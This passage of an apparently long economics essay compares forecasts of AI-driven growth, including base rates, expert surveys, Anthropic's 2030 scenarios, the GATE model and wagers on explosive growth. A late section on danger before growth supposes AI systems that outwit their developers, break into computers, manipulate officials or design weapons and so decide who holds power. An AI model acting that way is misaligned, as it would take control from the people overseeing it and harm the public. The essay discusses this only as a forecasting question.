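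If AI produced tested designs much faster than firms could install them, a rich country would have a backlog of better methods to adopt, as Korea did. Ten percent a year would be a reasonable guide to how fast it could grow while people still ran the factories and construction sites. No large country has sustained 20 percent, so forecasts of 30 percent need some reason why building and reorganizing would go faster than they did in China, such as robots that build other robots.

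### What the steady trend is worth as a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in the past, used as a starting guess about the future. The base rate for a takeoff depends on what one counts, although the 150 years of steady growth make it look low.

Suppose that the only real changes of growth regime were the two in Hanson's account, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. World output has doubled only about 27 times in the two million years that include both changes, which is one change per 13 or 14 doublings. At 3 percent growth, output will double about once in the next 25 years, so the chance of another change in that time is about 7 percent. Counting by years instead gives about one change per million years and a chance of about 1 in 40,000, but almost all of those years went into the first few doublings.

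A forecaster can also use just the record since 1870, which contains no such change. If n periods have passed without a change, Laplace's rule puts the chance of at least one in the next m periods at m/(n+m+1).

| Evidence | What one counts | Chance of a regime change in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Two changes in two million years | Years | 0.0025 percent |
| Two changes in about 27 doublings of world output | Doublings | 7 percent |
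| No change in the United States since 1870 | 156 years | 14 percent |
| No change in the United States since 1870 | About 7 doublings of total output | 11 percent |

For the American record, it hardly matters whether we count years or doublings, because doublings arrive at regular intervals under steady growth. Over all of history, the choice changes the answer by a factor of about 3,000. A commenter on Garfinkel's post explained that if we think changes in the growth rate come at random times, we should give every year equal weight, including the thousands of years when almost nothing happened. If we think they come from people trying new things, we should count doublings, which gives recent centuries most of the weight. Doublings seem the better unit, since a few million foragers had far fewer chances in a year to discover a new way of producing things than eight billion people have now.

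None of these percentages is very reliable, since the first two rest on two events and Laplace's rule gives a sizable chance to almost anything that has not happened yet. They also count only enormous changes in growth. Counting Philippon's three jumps in the yearly increase in productivity since the late 1600s would give a rate of about one per century, though jumps of that size are far from explosive. Garfinkel doubts the long acceleration but still thinks that two past jumps should make another one eventually more likely than not. The base rate does rule out near-certainty in either direction, so it doesn't support treating 2 percent growth as a law of nature or accepting Roodman's near-zero chance of avoiding an explosion.

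It also leaves out what is different about AI. In every period these numbers cover, people were essential to production. Oxen, steam engines and computers took over some tasks, but farms, factories and laboratories still needed workers. Before the 19th century, more output led to more workers, but very slowly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling people's incomes raised English population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and that England took more than a century to recover half of a population loss from plague. Since then, higher incomes have mostly led to smaller families.

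If machines could do a worker's whole job, more output would again lead to more labor, without the wait for children to grow up. No past growth rate was measured under those conditions, so neither the steady trend nor the long acceleration is direct evidence about them. As long as important tasks still need people, labor remains as hard to multiply as in 1870, and the steady record since then is a much better guide.

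## What AI growth forecasts assume, and whether GDP would show a takeoff

No past machine could do a worker's whole job, so forecasters have to judge how much slow adoption, bottleneck tasks and scarce capital would still limit growth if AI could. Their judgments differ so much that published forecasts range from a little over 2 percent a year to more than 30 percent. GDP may also be a poor thing to forecast if the events people most fear from AI could happen before output changes.

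### Why most published estimates are small

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Twelve lie between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30.

The twelve forecasts agree partly because they share methods and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than twelve separate calculations would be. Economists at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used Acemoglu's method of adding up savings. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, shares Acemoglu's assumption that AI will pay off in only 23 percent of the tasks it could affect. A BIS study assumed a boost of 1.5 points and cited earlier forecasts in support, including one by Goldman Sachs.

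The Goldman Sachs figure, from March 2023, is also 1.5 points a year for a decade, but that decade begins only once most businesses have adopted AI. The bank's economists noted that past productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses were using the technology. Their estimate excludes physical and outdoor work. Someone could accept it and still expect nothing unusual in the GDP figures before 2040.

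The estimate of 18 points comes from a 2024 paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Tasks are complements in their model too, but machines can do all of them within 20 years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares this estimate with Acemoglu's 0.71 percent over a whole decade, and attributes the gap to disagreements about which jobs AI can automate, how much friction will slow its use, and whether it can automate innovation.

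### What the experts expect

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to separate these disagreements in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy, and the general public. Each person first forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050 without any conditions, then again under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. They also said how likely each scenario was.

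In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks, robots can help in any home or factory, and research that used to take years takes months or even days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

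The median forecast in every group was 2.5 percent annual growth. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run, so the respondents expected a modest boost. The average economist nonetheless gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. For the rapid scenario, the experts as a whole forecast growth of around 4 percent, and the economists 3.5 percent.

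The 3.5 percent growth forecast is the most surprising number in the survey, because the rapid scenario comes close to the conditions under which growth models predict an explosion. Growing at 3.5 percent instead of 1.7 for 20 years would make output about 40 percent larger. Free cognitive work alone, without robots, might raise output by at least that much at a σ of 0.3. The economists must therefore expect people to adopt robots very slowly or other bottlenecks to appear. Karger and colleagues had reminded them that regulation, social norms and technical problems could delay the use of AI, and the respondents cited historical base rates and adoption lags.

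In the survey, most of the variation in long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) likewise suggests that the two camps differ in their starting beliefs more than in their beliefs about AI. Cunningham, by contrast, has argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The survey's rapid scenario has no upper limit on AI capabilities, so one respondent may have pictured a very good assistant with a robot body, and another a system far beyond any human expert. Some of the disagreement that the survey attributes to economic effects could therefore be disagreement about capabilities.

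### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In September 2026 the research institute of the AI developer Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030. Anthropic has an interest in how large people expect the effects of AI to be, although outside economists commented on a draft. Korinek and colleagues, who wrote the scenarios, attach no probabilities to them and do not call them predictions.

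Each scenario starts by multiplying the share of work that AI could affect by how often people use it for that work. In mid-2026 these were 14 and 10 percent, so AI took part in about 1.4 percent of paid work. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast that figure rises and how much each use saves. All three set σ at 0.5.

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
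| Share of work done with AI | 0 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Most of the extra output in the extreme scenario comes from extra capital. TFP is 13 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while the stock of machines, buildings and software is 56 percent larger. Capital in the model is normally worth about 3.5 years of output, so the extra capital would cost nearly two years of ordinary GDP. Americans, or foreigners lending to them, would have to finance that in the three and a half years from mid-2026, which means investing roughly half of GDP every year on top of normal investment. Even the substantial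 scenario needs about 14 percent of GDP a year in additional investment.

The results depend heavily on how readily people supply this capital. The model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rent its owners can charge. Korinek and colleagues admit that five years of saving at historical rates would produce less capital than this. They defend the assumption by arguing that AI mostly needs computers, which investors around the world finance and builders can install in a year or two. If the response is 1 percent instead of 3, the extreme scenario raises GDP by 21 percent and leaves the average wage 9 percent lower than without AI. If capital is unlimited at today's price, GDP rises by 43 percent and the average wage by 30 percent.

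The model leaves out robots and much of the feedback from research, which could make its growth forecasts too low. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that the outside economists disagreed. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

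News coverage has dropped most of these cautions. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark presented the extreme scenario at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) calls the $44 trillion figure a forecast, although Clark conceded that growth to that level from $30 trillion sounds outlandish. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) contrasts the scenario with a Forecasting Research Institute finding that about 80 percent of each group expect the world at the end of 2030 to look much as it does now.

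Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked which tasks AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, and then put each person's answers into the model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent a year by 2030, about twice the public's forecast when Karger and colleagues asked about growth directly. The surveys used different samples and dates, but the model probably accounts for a large part of the gap. People who expect AI to do most office tasks do not necessarily expect the economy to grow faster, but the model predicts faster growth from their answers because it assumes a generous supply of capital.

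### The case for 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas, who expect an explosion in AI capabilities but not in GDP, regard growth of 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They agree that nothing in standard growth theory rules out much faster growth. Their argument is that double-digit growth needs all of the following to hold:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
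- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. That leaves no important role for messy jobs, scarce physical inputs or services that customers want from a person.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest in order to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The five conditions are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities makes the outcome look too unlikely. If each had a 60 percent chance, multiplying would give only 8 percent. Several conditions could be met together. For example, cheap robots that could do any physical job would make automation broader, remove most of the messy jobs and speed up laboratory work all at once. The last condition may not be necessary, since fully automating production could be enough by itself. The argument depends most on the first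 two conditions, which are also the best supported, since every past technology left a good deal of work to people.

The baseline is less cautious than it sounds. Doubling output in 15 years requires average growth of 4.7 percent, and growth cannot jump there from 2 percent overnight. If it rose steadily instead, it would be about 7 percent by the end. Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI companies expect more because they extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI already does a great deal, to an economy made up mostly of other things. Other economists expect somewhat less. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Gad Levanon expects growth to average 3 to 4 percent through 2031 if there is no recession, driven by spending on products that AI makes possible.

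### A bet on 15 percent

In August 2026 Moll bet money on this view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest level up to a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions. The population figure must include only humans, even if official statistics one day count AI systems as people.

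MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, so the fast-growth side breaks even if the chance of 15 percent growth is 20 percent. The odds don't show exactly what anyone believes, because a payment of $40,000 is worth less to someone in an economy that is doubling every five years. A person who puts the chance at 25 percent might sensibly turn the bet down. An economist writing in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) would side with Moll. By November, according to EconoTimes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side. Robin Hanson had joined Moll's side, despite expecting a far larger jump in growth within a century or so.

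MacAskill would win the bet at the start of 2030 under the extreme Anthropic scenario, but growth would stay well below the threshold under the substantial one. The United States has also crossed the threshold before. Real GDP grew 17 to 19 percent in each year from 1941 to 1943, according to official statistics, when the government was buying huge numbers of ships and aircraft and millions of idle workers were available. An economy can evidently grow that fast for a few years without AI if it has enough spare capacity and a single buyer with very large demand.

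### The case for 10 percent and above

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* assumes that AI's effects will be slowed considerably, because even a brilliant AI has to wait for experiments, permits and people. Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of 30 percent or more assumes that AI will first automate AI research and that the resulting systems will then solve robotics and build factories. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, has advised people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

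Forecasts from technologists change quickly. Imas cites Elon Musk's prediction of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. In September 2026, The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* reported that Musk expected AI to lift American growth to about 4 percent in 2027. The Federal Reserve's median projection was 2.4 percent.

The most detailed model behind the high forecasts is GATE, which Epoch AI published in March 2025. In the model, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, the extra output pays for more computing power, and research adds to both. Under its standard settings, world output grows by 30 percent a year by 2035. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, but that 30 percent growth requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

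GATE includes bottlenecks. Its substitution setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.61, somewhat above the working range of 0.3 to 0.5. Even with bottlenecks, output can grow 20 percent a year for a while with 30 percent of tasks automated, if automation comes fast enough. If machines did those tasks for free and all the displaced workers were equally productive elsewhere, output could rise about 2.5-fold even without new investment, which is enough for five years of growth at 20 percent. At a σ of 0.3, the rise would be enough for less than three years.

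The assumption about investment is weaker. In GATE, a planner who knows how large the payoff will be decides how much to invest. The model's best policy for 2025 was to invest about $25 trillion in AI, roughly a fifth of world output, and actual investment was nowhere near that. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, the lead developer, as saying he doesn't personally predict that American growth will average 30 percent over the next ten years. The developers meant GATE to give qualitative insights, and its growth rates are best read as estimates of what would happen if people invested as though they were sure of success.

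Some models with autonomous AI give lower growth rates. RAND, an American research organization, simulated one world in which AI only assists people and another in which it can replace them completely. Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the second, but the median difference was 2.6 points because a minority of runs produced much larger gains. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, growth takes almost two decades to approach 10 percent.

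### The forecasts side by side

The smaller estimates in the table, marked with plus signs, are additions to ordinary growth. Some are for TFP and others are for output per hour. A 1% gain in TFP usually raises output per hour by about 1.5%, because firms respond by adding capital.

| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Growth a year | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 10 years | +0.07 points | AI cuts costs in less than 5 percent of work |
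| Penn Wharton | September 2025 | To 2035 | +0.15 points | Few tasks pay off, and adoption takes decades |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | 10 years after wide adoption | +1.5 points | AI replaces up to a quarter of current work, none of it physical |
| Karger and colleagues, median | March 2026 | 2030 and 2050 | 2.5% | Adoption lags and an aging population largely offset better AI |
| Musk | September 2026 | 2027 | 4% | Shortage of capital is the main obstacle |
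| Karger and colleagues, rapid AI progress | March 2026 | 2030 and 2050 | 3.5–4% | AI surpasses people, but society uses it slowly |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 10–15 years | 4–5% | Some essential work stays with people |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | September 2026 | 2030 | 5.4% | AI takes part in 12 percent of work |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | September 2026 | 2030 | 15.4% | AI takes part in 30 percent of work, and capital arrives very fast |
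| Amodei | February 2026 | Not stated | 10–15% | AI outperforms experts, while the physical world slows it somewhat |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | 20 years | 18% | Machines can eventually do every task |
| GATE | March 2025 | 2035 | 30% | Investors spend as if certain of the payoff |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | The next decade | 30% or more | Automated research quickly leads to robots |

Anyone who forecasts growth of more than 10 percent has to explain how physical work, or the capital to replace it, will stop being scarce within the forecast period. Forecasters often leave this out and predict better software, which does not explain it. The forecasters near the top of the table assume too little progress. Their estimates hold AI's abilities near the level of the year they were writing in, and AI has improved a great deal since 2024.

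### Whether danger could arrive before growth

In a 2020 essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to prevent a disaster. That point could come years before GDP growth speeds up. An AI system that could outwit its developers, break into other computers, manipulate officials or design weapons might determine who holds power while most firms were still learning to use its predecessor.

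The argument fits what economists say about adoption. If businesses need a decade to reorganize around a new technology, it will have little effect on output for most of that decade. A developer that used its best system only for its own research would delay the effect further, because statisticians value such research largely at cost. They value most government services the same way. A government that spent $10 billion on a decisive cyberweapon would add $10 billion to GDP, about 0.03 percent of the American total, whatever the weapon could do.

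The atomic bomb is a precedent for a major change that nobody could have predicted from the national accounts. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of one year's American GDP, and the bomb changed the balance of power within weeks of its first test.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will outperform every human expert before 2029 at more than 50 percent, and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil puts that chance at about 20 percent and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. If Kokotajlo is right, GDP statistics for 2027 will arrive too late to serve as a warning.

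Charles Jones has made the related point that bottlenecks slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms. Making a new vaccine takes a discovery, trials, factories, refrigerated trucks and nurses, and a delay in any of them holds up the rest. Someone who wants to cause harm can attack whichever step is easiest to break. In the CES function, likewise, a failing task lowers output far more than an equally large improvement raises it. So the bottlenecks that make an economic explosion unlikely don't protect against sabotage, and in a tightly linked economy they are a reason to worry more about it. This asymmetry also explains why cyberattacks appear in Moll and Imas's list.

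### What GDP would miss

GDP could understate even a beneficial takeoff. Suppose a million people who each paid an accountant $200 for a tax return switch to a free chatbot and spend the money on restaurant meals. The accountants find work in the restaurants. If statisticians treat the chatbot as a new product rather than a cheaper accountant, spending on tax returns falls by $200 million and spending on meals rises by $200 million. GDP is unchanged, although people now have both the tax returns and the meals.

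GDP also leaves out most of what people do for themselves at home, so an AI tutor that helps a child with homework adds little to GDP beyond the price of a subscription. Korinek and colleagues give no value to AI's use in the home for this reason. These gaps mostly concern information and advice, so they don't explain every disappointing GDP figure. If AI built twice as many houses or cars, statisticians would count them.

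This is the main reply to Kokotajlo. Persuasion and hacking may need little equipment, but an AI system that replaced the human workforce, or an army that could defeat every other, would need factories, mines and power plants. When the United States mobilized for the Second World War, the effect appeared in GDP at once. Some bets on explosive growth use the same idea. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a wager that Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if, by 2043, either world output or world energy use rises 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year. Energy use is a useful second test because nobody has to estimate its price or quality.

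The reply is right about physical power, but it does not address the point about timing. An industry that makes up 0.1 percent of GDP and doubles its output every year adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third. By the fifth year it adds 1.6 points, when it is 32 times its original size. Data on a self-reproducing robot industry would show its expansion from the start, while GDP would show it clearly only several years later.

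### Figures that would move first

Some statistics should therefore change well before total output does. The Anthropic scenarios give the clearest benchmarks, because they all start from the same values in mid-2026. Almost all of the difference in GDP between them comes after 2027, but AI use diverges sooner. At the start of 2028, AI takes part in about 2 percent of paid work in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 or 8 percent in the extreme one.

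| Figure | Ordinary reading | What would signal acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Share of paid work done with AI | About 1.4 percent in mid-2026 | Around 7 percent by early 2028 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.6 to 2.3 percent a year | Several years above the postwar boom's 3.3 percent |
| Workers' share of income | About 60 percent | A fall of 4 points in four years, which took about four decades after 1980 |
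| Pay in manual jobs compared with office jobs | Both rise at similar rates | Manual pay pulls sharply ahead as office work becomes abundant |
| Output of robots, chips and power equipment | Steady growth, with human workers | Output doubles every year or two without more workers |
| Energy use | Slow growth | Growth several times faster than in recent decades |
| Long-term interest rates after inflation | A few percent at most | A large rise in many countries at once |

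The table includes interest rates because investors try to anticipate growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, and firms that expect very high returns want to borrow more, so both would push rates up before the growth arrived. Rates also rise for other reasons, such as government borrowing, and investors can be wrong.

The pay of electricians and nurses may be the most informative figure for distinguishing Moll and Imas's scenario from Aschenbrenner's. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, which has no new robots, pay outside office work is 34 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and office pay is 11.5 percent lower. Rapidly rising pay for manual work would mean that AI had made cognitive work abundant and that physical work was limiting growth. If that pay then stopped rising while output kept accelerating, machines would probably have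 started doing the physical work too.

A dangerous system that its developer kept for internal use would not show up in any of these figures. Evidence of such a system has to come from tests of what AI systems can do, and from what developers disclose about how much of their own research AI now performs.
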